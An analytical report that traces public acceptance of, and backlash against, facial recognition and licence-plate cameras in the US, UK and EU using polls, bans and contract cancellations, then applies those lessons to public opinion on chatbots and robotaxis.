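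Refusing also achieves little. The government already has every traveler's passport photo. Ten volunteers noticed that the cameras pointed at the line, so they appeared in other people's pictures anyway, and four pointed out that the officer still scanned the photo on their ID. A traveler in Fort Lauderdale reported that an angry officer had already taken the picture and said there were a thousand cameras in the airport and "a camera in your phone too". The officer was using the phone to argue that objecting was pointless, which encourages resignation rather than approval.

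Face scans can also be convenient. British Airways found that it could board its largest aircraft in 22 minutes with face scanning at the gate, less than half the usual time. A passenger may accept a scan to board faster without having changed their mind about surveillance or given up on resisting it.

Low refusal at airports is also a poor guide to what people would do elsewhere. The British public is more willing to accept live police scanning at airports than anywhere else, and travelers, unlike shoppers or pedestrians, expect identity checks.

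### When doing nothing means no scan

Airports scan travelers' faces unless they object. In Chinese shops and on Moscow's metro, customers have to sign up to pay by face and can still pay by card or phone. Habit therefore leads to fewer refusals at airports and fewer sign-ups for face payment.

Neither rate measures opinion directly. Someone whose transit card works has little reason to register their face, even if they have no objection, and a person who registers may only want to get through the gate faster. Where both methods take about the same time, it would be more informative to know how many people try face payment and then go back to a card, since they have switched payment methods twice.

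People who use facial recognition don't necessarily prefer it. If the Chinese surveys of 2019 and 2020 reflect the same public, at least 65% of people there had used it but would rather have used something else.

### Would people walk around a police camera?

On a British street, people can refuse a live scan only by staying out of the camera's view. The Home Office survey of England and Wales in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* asked people whether knowing that police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area would affect whether they went there.

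| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| **It would make no difference** | 67% |
| **Would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there** | 17% |
| **Would be more willing to enter** | 8% |
| **Would avoid it completely** | 4% |
| **Unsure** | 5% |

About 21% would avoid the area or consider it, nearly twice the 11% who opposed police use of facial recognition. So at least one person in ten might avoid the area without opposing the technology. They may want to avoid a false match or a conversation with a police officer.

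Other people object to live scanning but would still go where it is used. While 8% thought scanning for suspects was never acceptable, only 4% would completely avoid places that do it, so at least half of those who rejected the practice outright would not stay away completely. Resignation could explain this, but the difficulty of staying away may be a better explanation, because people need to get to work and to the shops.

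In *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid an area where police use facial recognition, or consider avoiding it. Men, people aged 16 to 34, LGB+ people and graduates were more likely to consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, while people aged 55 and over were more likely to feel drawn to it. Support for police use shows a similar age divide.

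Fewer people usually act on intentions like these than say they will. After British towns installed ordinary street cameras about 20 years ago, the share of residents who began visiting places they had avoided was only an eighth to a half of the share who had expected to. If the same ratio held here, the 21% would shrink to between 3% and 10%. This is a rough guide at best, because the ratio comes from people who expected to go out more, not people who expect to stay away.

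People also have to notice the cameras to avoid them, and few have. Pedestrian counts would measure avoidance better than more surveys. Many town centers already count passers-by automatically, so researchers could compare a street on days with and without a van, and use a similar street nearby to allow for weather and the day of the week. If 4% of people stayed away, the difference would show up after enough deployments. But shoppers who wanted the extra security could offset some of the drop, so the counts would show the net effect rather than the number of people who objected.

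### Are frequent flyers more tolerant?

If the people who pass through the cameras most often were the most relaxed about them, that would be a sign of normalization. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) interprets its own poll this way. Support for facial recognition software rose from 42% of registered voters in June 2019 to 48% in August 2025. With about 2,000 people in each survey, chance would normally produce a gap of no more than about three points, so the rise is probably real. The question was about the technology in general, so we can't tell whether people were thinking of phones, airports or police.

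Support rose most among Republicans, white voters, richer households and young people. The polling company suggests that white, better-off Americans in their peak working years are the most likely to stand in airport security lines and are giving the technology the benefit of the doubt. It inferred this from race, age and income, and did not measure how often they fly.

Income could produce the same pattern even if flying had no effect. Better-off people were also more supportive of police use in the British poll by Ipsos, which American checkpoints can't explain. But the American income gap has opened since 2019, so a lasting difference between rich and poor can't fully explain it. Something changed more for better-off Americans. It could be airport scanning, but it could also be something else, such as their use of banking apps or their experience of AI at work.

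The age pattern fits the frequent-flyer explanation less well. If time in airport lines drove the change, people in their peak working years should have gained the most, but young people were among the biggest gainers and narrowed the gap with older people. Morning Consult also describes older and poorer Americans as the likely obstacle to wider use, and suggests that they encounter the technology mainly on their own devices. That suggestion is probably wrong about older people, at least in Britain, where few of the oldest have used face unlock. If it were right, it would be evidence against the idea that using face unlock makes people more accepting of other face scans, because the people who knew facial recognition from their phones would be the least supportive.

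Politics is another possible cause. Republicans were six points more supportive than Democrats in 2019 and 12 points more in 2025. The Trump administration's use of the technology for immigration enforcement might explain the wider gap. A change of party in the White House can't, because Donald Trump was president on both dates.

The spread of the cameras allowed a much better test. The TSA had them in 16 airports in early 2023 and more than 250 by May 2025. Researchers could have surveyed people who fly mainly from the early airports and people who fly mainly from the later ones, before and after the early airports got cameras. Comparing how much each group's answers changed, among people with similar incomes, would have separated the effect of the cameras from differences between people who fly and people who don't.

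### Telling acceptance from resignation

Refusal rates alone can't show whether people accept face scans or are merely resigned to them, but a trial that made refusing easier could. At randomly chosen gates, staff could ask each citizen, "Camera or passport check?", with both options equally quick, while the other gates ran as usual. Resigned people would start choosing the passport check, while those who accept the scan would have no reason to change.

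Such a trial would need about 8,400 travelers in each group to detect a rise in refusal from 0.28% to 0.56% by the usual statistical standards, and a large international airport handles that many in a few days. The TSA's 2019 test came close to this design because agents asked about opting out, but that question still presents the scan as the normal choice, and the test had no comparison group.

A short survey just after the scan would show whether travelers accept it or are resigned to it, which their behavior can't show. Researchers could ask whether they would have preferred a document check that took the same time, and whether they thought refusing would affect how much the government knows about them. Travelers who would have preferred the document check but thought refusing would make no difference are resigned. Those with no preference have accepted the scan or never minded it. To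 show that people had come to accept it, researchers would have to ask the same travelers again over several years and find that their preference for a document check faded.

Existing surveys only partly show whether people avoid or refuse face scans. Australia's privacy surveys found a growing sense of having no choice, but about data in general, not face scans. China may offer the clearest evidence, because where its 2025 rules require an alternative to a face scan, hotels, landlords and shops could count how many customers choose it. If the people who told surveyors they preferred an alternative meant it, and staff tell them one exists, large numbers should now be declining the scan.

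## When does tolerance turn into political opposition, and does the opposition last?

Few American travelers refuse a face scan at the airport, but some towns and cities have rejected surveillance cameras. Between 2019 and 2021, about two dozen American governments restricted facial recognition, although most Americans told Pew in 2019 that they trusted the police with it. In 2025 and 2026, nearly 300 governments canceled contracts for license plate cameras, which people had tolerated for years. Britain kept adding face cameras over the whole period.

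National approval of facial recognition did not reliably predict where a backlash would start. Backlash tended to start where a scandal was easy to picture, people distrusted whoever was using the data, campaigners were ready, and a local body had the power to reject the technology. Many places that seem to meet most of these conditions did nothing.

### The bans of 2019 to 2021

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the city also required officials to get approval from its elected Board of Supervisors for other surveillance technology and to publish impact reports, and it let residents sue over violations. Boston and Portland, Oregon, later passed similar restrictions.

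Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, later counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The totals differ slightly because some laws restrict the technology without banning it. By either count, the bans covered a tiny share of America's thousands of local governments.

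Critics of facial recognition already had a strong argument when protests against police racism gave them a political opening in 2020. Studies had found that the software made more mistakes with Black people, and some cities were worried about it by 2019, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology* reported. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the country, and several cities passed bans in the months that followed. In Jackson, Mississippi, councilors cited privacy and the risk of "supercharged" discrimination.

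The 2020 protests were about police violence, not cameras, but they helped campaigners who had been working on surveillance for years. *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (Conrey and Haney, 2024) gives the example of New York City, which passed a law after the protests and several years of organizing that requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools.

Technology companies pulled back in the same weeks. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, so these decisions mattered more as a signal than as a limit on police use.

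Cities banned police use of facial recognition even though a national majority trusted the police with it. A city council answers to its own voters, and cities such as San Francisco and Portland are more liberal than the country. How much each side cared probably mattered too. Someone who mildly trusts the police with facial recognition is unlikely to vote against a councilor for banning it, while people who want a ban will come to the council meeting.

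### What became of the bans

Some of the bans were already being weakened or reversed by 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022).

| Place | Original restriction | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Virginia** | Ban on local police use, approved in 2021 | Police could use approved software from July 2022 |
| **New Orleans** | Ban in force from 2021 | The city allowed police use in limited situations |
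| **California** | Ban on use with police body cameras and other mobile devices, passed in 2019 | An attempt to make it permanent failed, so it expired at the end of 2022 |
| **Vermont** | Near-total ban on police use | Lawmakers added an exception for child sex crimes in 2021 |

Crime was the main argument for ending the bans. New Orleans had 67% more homicide reports over two years than in the previous two, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the city's ban. In California, news of smash-and-grab robberies made legislators reluctant to extend the state's ban.

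The companies had also learned from their defeats. Virginia approved its ban with little input from the industry, and a year later lobbyists proposed an alternative. The new law lets police use software that scores at least 98% in a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups. It forbids real-time surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause in a warrant application. Lashrecse Aird, the former legislator who led the campaign for the ban, said companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

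By then the software had improved, which weakened the case for any ban that lawmakers had justified by its errors. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought accuracy was the wrong test, because the real problem with a biased police force is "the person holding" the tool. Opponents who had relied on error rates found it harder to make that argument once the rates fell.

Even where bans survived, some police found ways around them. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found officials who thought they could still use the technology. In Austin, Texas, police had an officer elsewhere run searches for them, and he emailed them most of the results. The city council said it had not known about a complaint about the searches.

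But most of the laws remain. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws specifically on facial recognition. States kept adding limits after cities stopped passing bans. Oregon set the first state limit in 2017, a narrow rule on body cameras, and 15 states limited police use by the end of 2024, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). The two state totals probably differ because the guide and the article count different kinds of law.

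The political push for bans therefore lasted about two years, but most of the bans stayed in force after it ended. Later laws mostly set conditions on police use instead of forbidding it.

### The revolt against license plate cameras

License plate readers photograph every passing plate, not faces, and networked software can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks. British engineers developed the readers in the mid-1970s to help with terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know* (Seets 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis. The leading American supplier, Flock Safety, was founded in 2017 and now has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States. The company estimates that they helped with over a million investigations in 2025.

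The plate cameras are a useful comparison because Americans had lived with them for years. They also resemble retrospective facial recognition in that police collect data on everyone and search it later. Plate cameras are easier to avoid than facial recognition, though, because people can go out without their cars.

Opposition first grew out of immigration enforcement. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that residents of several cities feared local data was helping the federal government deport people and were urging officials to drop Flock's cameras. Flock then had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

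The complaint broadened in August, when The Washington Post reported that officers had used the cameras to spy on former partners, a kind of misuse that people with no reason to fear deportation could also imagine. Ten days later the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, published a list of more than 140 cases of misuse, including stalking and wrongful stops (*Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse*, 2026).

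Cancellations then accelerated, although the campaigners who track them use different rules.

| Source | Period | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| **Common Dreams' *Flock camera backlash*** | 2021 to May 2026 | 82, of which 39 came in 2026 |
| **TechSpot's *Cities dropping Flock surveillance cameras***, citing the campaign group Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | 214, of which 90 came in August |
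| **Institute for Justice's *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026)** | January 2025 to 28 August 2026 | 137 |
| **Institute for Justice (2026)** | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |

The first two counts imply that cancellations rose from about eight a month in early 2026 to 90 in August. The last two imply about 2.7 a day from late August to late October, though some of those may be older cancellations that the law firm discovered later. The firm's list also includes Newburgh, New York, twice, but errors this small don't change the overall pattern. The 284 governments are still less than 6% of the number of agencies that had contracts.

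The reasons varied. Tewksbury, Massachusetts, cited a lack of community support for the technology, and the police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". Officials in Itasca County, Minnesota, called the contract "easy money to cut". Police chiefs and sheriffs, rather than elected councils, made or announced at least eight of the 30 decisions listed for October.

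Each cancellation also makes the cameras less valuable to the remaining police departments, which pay partly for access to other towns' data. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, called the system "less useful" now that other local governments had left it. Scattered protests could therefore cause the network to collapse, since police departments that face no local opposition may still leave as it shrinks.

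Some people acted against the cameras without waiting for officials. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who blocked a camera's view several times a week with a yellow sign on the end of a long roof rake. In September, the Crystal police announced that they would end all involvement with the cameras. Elliott recounts that an Ohio man cut down a Flock pole and avoided indictment despite photographs of the act. Greenport, New York, dropped its contract after vandalism and intense public debate.

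State officials, including Republicans, joined in. On 31 August Florida's transportation department ordered the removal of plate readers from land alongside state highways within 30 days, citing "concerning reports of misuse", according to *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs*. Texas's governor ordered state agencies to stop funding plate readers. In Utah, investigators found that agencies in 45 states had searched ten cameras in one county 5.1 million times, and the governor asked the state's Privacy Commission to look into the rules.

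Flock changed its rules in late August. Cities can now block other agencies from searching their cameras for immigration enforcement while still allowing searches about violent crime. The company also promised to require a case code for every search by the end of 2026 and to cut the standard storage period from 30 days to seven. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose local affiliates had campaigned for many of the cancellations, called the changes "a thinly veiled PR attempt".

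### Did public opinion turn too?

Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* reports a YouGov survey of 20,000 Americans in which 46% opposed the cameras in their communities and 38% favored them. A majority had favored them the year before. If the question was the same both times, support fell by at least 12 points in a year, far more than the police trust figure in Britain fell in six years.

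Sampling error can't explain such a fall in a survey of 20,000 people, but a change in wording could. Other polls also vary widely. The National Policing Institute, a police research body, surveyed 1,435 adults for *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* and found 54.4% opposed and 34.6% in favor. CivicScience found the reverse, with 43% at least somewhat in favor and 36% opposed. Since the two polls got opposite results in the same period, neither is strong evidence on its own, though the plate cameras had clearly become controversial.

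Nearly 60% of respondents in the policing institute's survey also favored keeping existing programs, according to Police1's *Survey* (2026). If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% opposed police use of the cameras but still favored keeping existing programs. Many respondents said stronger safeguards would increase their support, so some opponents may have objected more to the rules than to the cameras.

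The plate cameras had seemed accepted mainly because most people had driven past them for years with little reason to form an opinion. The first detailed news many of them heard was bad. By September 2026, 61% of Americans were hearing about Flock, and a majority put privacy rights ahead of safety concerns, according to *What the Flock?* (2026) from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

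This is evidence against normalization, at least in its strong form. If routine exposure had made Americans comfortable with the cameras, they should have been somewhat resistant to stories of misuse. But people could be more attached to face unlock, which benefits them every day, than to a camera on a pole that mostly benefits the police.

### Immigration agents and Ring

Since 2025, American immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search for their faces in government databases. The app has the features that made the plate cameras controversial, including use by agencies that many people distrust. One Senate bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would ban the two main immigration agencies from using facial recognition, but it had stalled by late August 2026. The state and local governments that had refused to share plate data could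 not vote on whether federal agents use the app.

In September 2025, YouGov asked 8,832 US adults a related question, whether immigration agents should use license plate data to track undocumented immigrants. *Do you support or oppose the use of license‑plate reader data* (2025) found 42% in favor and 42% opposed, but 32% were strongly opposed and only 24% strongly in favor. *Would you support or oppose the sharing of license‑plate reader data* (2025) found a similar gap on local governments sharing the data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement, with 33% strongly opposed and 23% strongly in favor. These percentages are correct only if both polls list the answers in YouGov's usual order. Even when the public is evenly split, a council meeting can be one-sided because people with strong views are the ones who attend.

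Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, drew a faster reaction. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl commercial for a feature that searches neighbors' cameras for a lost dog, and critics pointed out that the same network could look for people. Within days Ring and Flock abandoned a planned partnership that would have let police who use Flock ask Ring owners for video. Ring cited the time and resources the project required, but given the timing, the criticism probably contributed.

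Ring's customers choose their cameras, as phone owners choose face unlock. In Conrey and Haney's survey of 299 Americans, people who used more consumer surveillance technology were more accepting of police surveillance. This would fit the idea that comfort with consumer devices spills over to police use, but people who are already relaxed about surveillance may buy more cameras. The Ring episode also suggests that customers who like a product can object when its maker links it to the police.

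### Britain expands while it consults

British police received much of the same bad publicity but continued to use facial recognition. Elworthy (2026) reports the first police use of live facial recognition in Cambridgeshire in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Metropolitan Police plan to install fixed cameras in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after Croydon's cameras scanned more than 470,000 passers-by. In November Big Brother Watch (2026) condemned a new trial in which 100 of the force's officers scan faces with handheld devices, a practice that was the least popular police use in the Home Office's survey.

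Ministers also want to use the cameras for immigration enforcement, a purpose that turned Americans against plate readers. Documents the Home Office released in October describe live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead the system to flag people wrongly.

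Campaigners are as well organized in Britain as in the United States. In August eight groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned rollout of facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). They wrote to the force because it decides which technology to deploy, and British councils have no vote. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that police and businesses had spread the technology without any specific law on it.

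The government consulted on such a law from December 2025 to February 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, ministers concluded that the public supported specific legislation but disagreed about what it should contain. Consultation respondents choose to take part, so their answers are weaker evidence of public opinion than the Home Office's random survey, which the government also considered.

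The plan would let police use facial recognition only where they have intelligence that wanted people could be present. The planned watchdog would also take over the work of existing ones. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the new body would have enough money. As of mid-November, the government had not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026).

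The Home Office has already invested in tripling the number of vans without waiting for the law. A government can respond to worry about a technology by regulating it while still expanding its use, and the regulation may make the expansion easier to defend.

### The European Union's partial ban

The EU took the opposite approach and began with a prohibition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or specific victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

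A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop if it is refused. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants Britain to copy this rule. The Metropolitan Police's long watchlists would be hard to fit within the EU's exceptions, which are meant for particular people and threats.

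The Act treats retrospective searches much more leniently. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live scanning with none of these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. Legislators mostly settled these rules through negotiation, without a revolt like the one against Flock, so a law can restrict surveillance even when few people are paying attention.

### Testing the conditions

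The cases suggest four conditions for a backlash: a vivid trigger, a distrusted user, organized opponents and a local body able to refuse.

| Case | Trigger | Distrusted user | Organized opponents | Local body able to refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US cities, 2019–2021** | Evidence of racial bias, then Floyd's murder | Police | Yes | City councils | About 23 bans |
| **US plate cameras, 2025–2026** | Deportation fears, then stalking by officers | Federal agents, some police, Flock | Yes | Councils, sheriffs, police chiefs | 284 cancellations |
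| **Immigration agents' face scans** | Scans in the street | Federal agents | Yes | None | Stalled bill |
| **London** | Wrongful stops and an arrest | Police, for some residents | Yes | None | More cameras |
| **West Lafayette, Indiana, 2021–2022** | National news | Little sign of it | A few supporters | City council | Two failed bans |

The American cities seem to differ from London and the immigration agents' case in that they had the power to refuse. But British people also support police facial recognition more than Americans support plate cameras, so British councils might have approved the vans if asked. The London Assembly, which has no veto, did not oppose the vans.

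The last condition is also missing at American airports. Few people have campaigned against the TSA's cameras, and the Senate bill to protect the right to refuse has stalled. Elliott noted that Americans who had spent the summer fighting license plate cameras let a machine photograph them at the checkpoint. Almost nobody outside privacy groups commented when the TSA proposed sharing biometric data between its programs.

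West Lafayette is a harder case because its council could have banned facial recognition and chose not to. David Sanders, a city councilor, proposed a ban, but officials failed twice in six months to pass one. The mayor, a former police officer, said a ban would be short-sighted. Sanders thought concern about low morale among officers was "dominating people's reactions". The ban may have failed because the police were not distrusted enough, but that explanation is post hoc. By 2022 crime was also rising and the national protests had faded, so timing may have mattered as much as trust.

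The city and town of Newburgh, New York, offer a closer comparison. The city canceled its Flock contract after residents and councilmembers worried that federal agents could gather the data, while the neighboring town kept its cameras. Both places were exposed to the same national news about Flock and had elected officials who could cancel, so those two conditions were not enough to cause a cancellation. The city and town may have differed in how many residents feared federal agents or how well those residents organized, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

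Thousands of other places had the same trigger, the same supplier and an official able to cancel, and kept their cameras. A list of conditions drawn from successful revolts says little about how often they produce one. Suppose that 6% of places with the cameras cancel, and that three-quarters of those had an organized local group. If half of the places that kept the cameras also had one, the chance of cancellation in a place with a group would be

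(0.06 × 0.75) / (0.06 × 0.75 + 0.94 × 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If only a tenth of the places that kept them had a group, the chance would be about 32%. Researchers could measure the real figure by randomly choosing several hundred places with Flock contracts, recording the conditions in each as of early 2026, and checking which places later canceled. Until then, the conditions are more useful for explaining past revolts than for predicting new ones.

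### Will the cancellations last?

Canceling a contract is easier to reverse than a ban, because a new council or sheriff can sign another contract. The trade blog Breached.company's *Flock ALPR contract cancellations* (2026) expects license-plate cameras from Flock or a rival such as Axon to return after a well-timed crime story. It argues that only New Hampshire and Vermont have really constrained the technology, because they passed laws. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data within three minutes unless it matches an active investigation, so they can still spot a stolen car but can't trace where everyone else has been.

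Some places have tried to restrict what later officials can do. El Paso, Texas, shut down its 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without council approval. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon cameras as replacements, and Albany, California, turned down Motorola's. These councils were rejecting the technology, not just Flock. The Institute for Justice's total leaves out places that switched suppliers, so it doesn't show how many did so.

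A rise in crime could bring the cameras back, as it helped undo the ban in New Orleans. Michigan Public reports that police leaders say the cameras help find stolen vehicles and missing people, and that a preliminary study suggests they deter car theft. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that President Trump has said he likes them. His support could divide the opposition by party, though so far Republican officials in Florida and Texas have opposed the cameras.

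The complaint against plate cameras may also last longer than the one against facial recognition. Engineers could reduce the errors that justified many of the face recognition bans, but a more accurate plate reader would make it easier for an officer to stalk someone. Better rules on access could address that complaint, and Flock has started to offer them. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley has proposed stricter rules, while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley want a ban.

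## What does this record imply for forecasts of how people will react to capable AI?

Someone predicting in 2017 how the public would react to facial recognition would have needed separate forecasts of use, stated acceptance, salience and law, because predicting one from another would have given the wrong result. Most British adults tried face unlock over the next few years, but trust in police use of the technology fell. Most Americans trusted the police with it in 2019, yet about two dozen American governments had restricted it by the end of 2021, after which cities stopped passing bans.

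People are already reacting differently to the same four targets in the case of AI. Half of American adults use chatbots, but opinion of AI is no better than it was in 2023. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in 40 of 41 local contests. As AI systems take on more skilled work, a forecast of "the public reaction" will be of little use unless it specifies which of the four targets it covers.

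### Use rose, but opinion did not follow

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About a quarter used one every day. The true rise may be larger, because Pew had earlier asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which also counts those who tried one once and gave up.

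Chatbots have spread faster than face unlock did. About two years after Face ID came out, 13% of participants in an American phone study unlocked their phones by face. About two years after ChatGPT was released in 2022, 34% of American adults had used it at least once.

If using a technology made people comfortable with it, worry about AI should have fallen as ChatGPT spread. The table compares that spread with answers to repeated poll questions from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026).

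| Share of American adults | Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Have used ChatGPT** | Gottfried and colleagues | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| **Think AI does more harm than good** | Gallup | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| **The same, ages 18 to 29** | Gallup | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| **More concerned than excited about AI, ages 18 to 29** | Pew Research Center | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
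| **The same, ages 50 to 64** | Pew Research Center | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| **Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete** | Quinnipiac University | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |

Gallup's figures show how risky it is to extend a trend. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as we would expect if AI were becoming normalized. Extending that line would have given a forecast of about 27% for 2026, but the actual figure was 39%. Even a forecast of no change would have been eight points too low. A sensible range for next year's figure would have to span nearly 20 points.

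The age pattern also counts against normalization. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet concern has risen fastest among the youngest. The share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points since 2023. Young people also use face unlock the most and support police cameras the least, but the camera polls compared age groups at only one point in time. The AI polls show the heaviest users becoming more worried over time as their use increased.

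Chatbots may not have caused the worry. People under 30 are also starting careers, and according to Gallup, the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Within that age group, chatbot users could still be calmer than non-users.

Using AI could also calm people, but too little to stop concern from rising. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Suppose that using a chatbot makes a person 10 points less likely to be mainly concerned. Since 49% of adults use one, that would have lowered the national figure by about five points. Other factors, such as news about layoffs and distrust of the companies, must then have raised it by 20.

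Many people both use AI and distrust it. According to YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans in a February 2026 poll had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% did both.

### What happens when people are given the tool

Researchers have run a randomized trial of ChatGPT, though nobody ran one of face unlock. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults for *Rage Against the Machine?* and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI, their jobs and social policy.

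The researchers had registered a prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. Instead, people who used it thought AI more beneficial to themselves and to society, and were less likely to call it a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs.

Yet *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) reports that people who used the AI tool were also more likely to support government job guarantees and retraining programs. Haslberger and his co-authors think this is because people who found the tool useful still expected it to hurt others. That explanation was not part of their registered plan, so it needs a new test. But if it is right, personal use makes people want both fewer limits on AI and more protection from its effects, and a poll that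 asks only about "regulation" would not separate the two.

This is the best evidence that using an AI tool changes views of how governments should treat AI, but it is narrow. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so the trial tested the effect of one more session, about half an hour long, on people who had signed up early. The researchers surveyed them straight afterwards and did not follow up months later. They also did not survey them beforehand, though random assignment makes up for that. The trial took place when ChatGPT was new and few workplaces had adopted it.

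*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Participants rated themselves as more dependent on AI by the end, but both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. The average positive score fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and the average negative score fell further, from 3.45 to 3.17. People may respond to street cameras in a similar way, since they can stop noticing them without coming to like them. But the study had no comparison group, and national concern about AI rose over the same period, so it would be unwise to expect the whole public to follow the same pattern.

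Information can also change people's opinions without their using the tool. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Favorable messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. If short messages can shift views, a poll taken before a political fight begins is a poor guide to how people will vote after hearing both sides for several months.

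### Robotaxis

San Francisco is the strongest case of a public growing more favorable to AI that operates around it. In September 2023, 44% of the city's voters supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers there and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, asked the same question both times and interviewed 802 voters in the second poll, so chance can't explain the 23-point gain in support.

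Laurin's work on rationalization would predict a gain like this, but the reasons supporters gave suggest that many had learned something about the service. Asked to explain their support in their own words, 30% said the driverless cars were safer than human drivers, 18% said the service was dependable or efficient, and 16% said it was safer than ordinary ride-hailing.

The country as a whole is a rough comparison group for San Francisco. JD Power (2026) reported that the share of American consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, but that their confidence in it did not keep pace. Since Americans elsewhere learned about self-driving cars without warming to them much, something local probably helped San Franciscans accept them.

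Support for robotaxis also tends to be higher where they operate. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers, 52% of those living where the robotaxi company Waymo operates thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere, according to InsideEVs. In an earlier study, JD Power found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities that had the cars and 20% of the general population. Riders choose to ride, so the 76% partly reflects who gets in. The 14-point gap between non-riders in robotaxi cities and the general population is more informative because those non-riders had only lived near the cars, though companies may have started in cities that already liked new technology.

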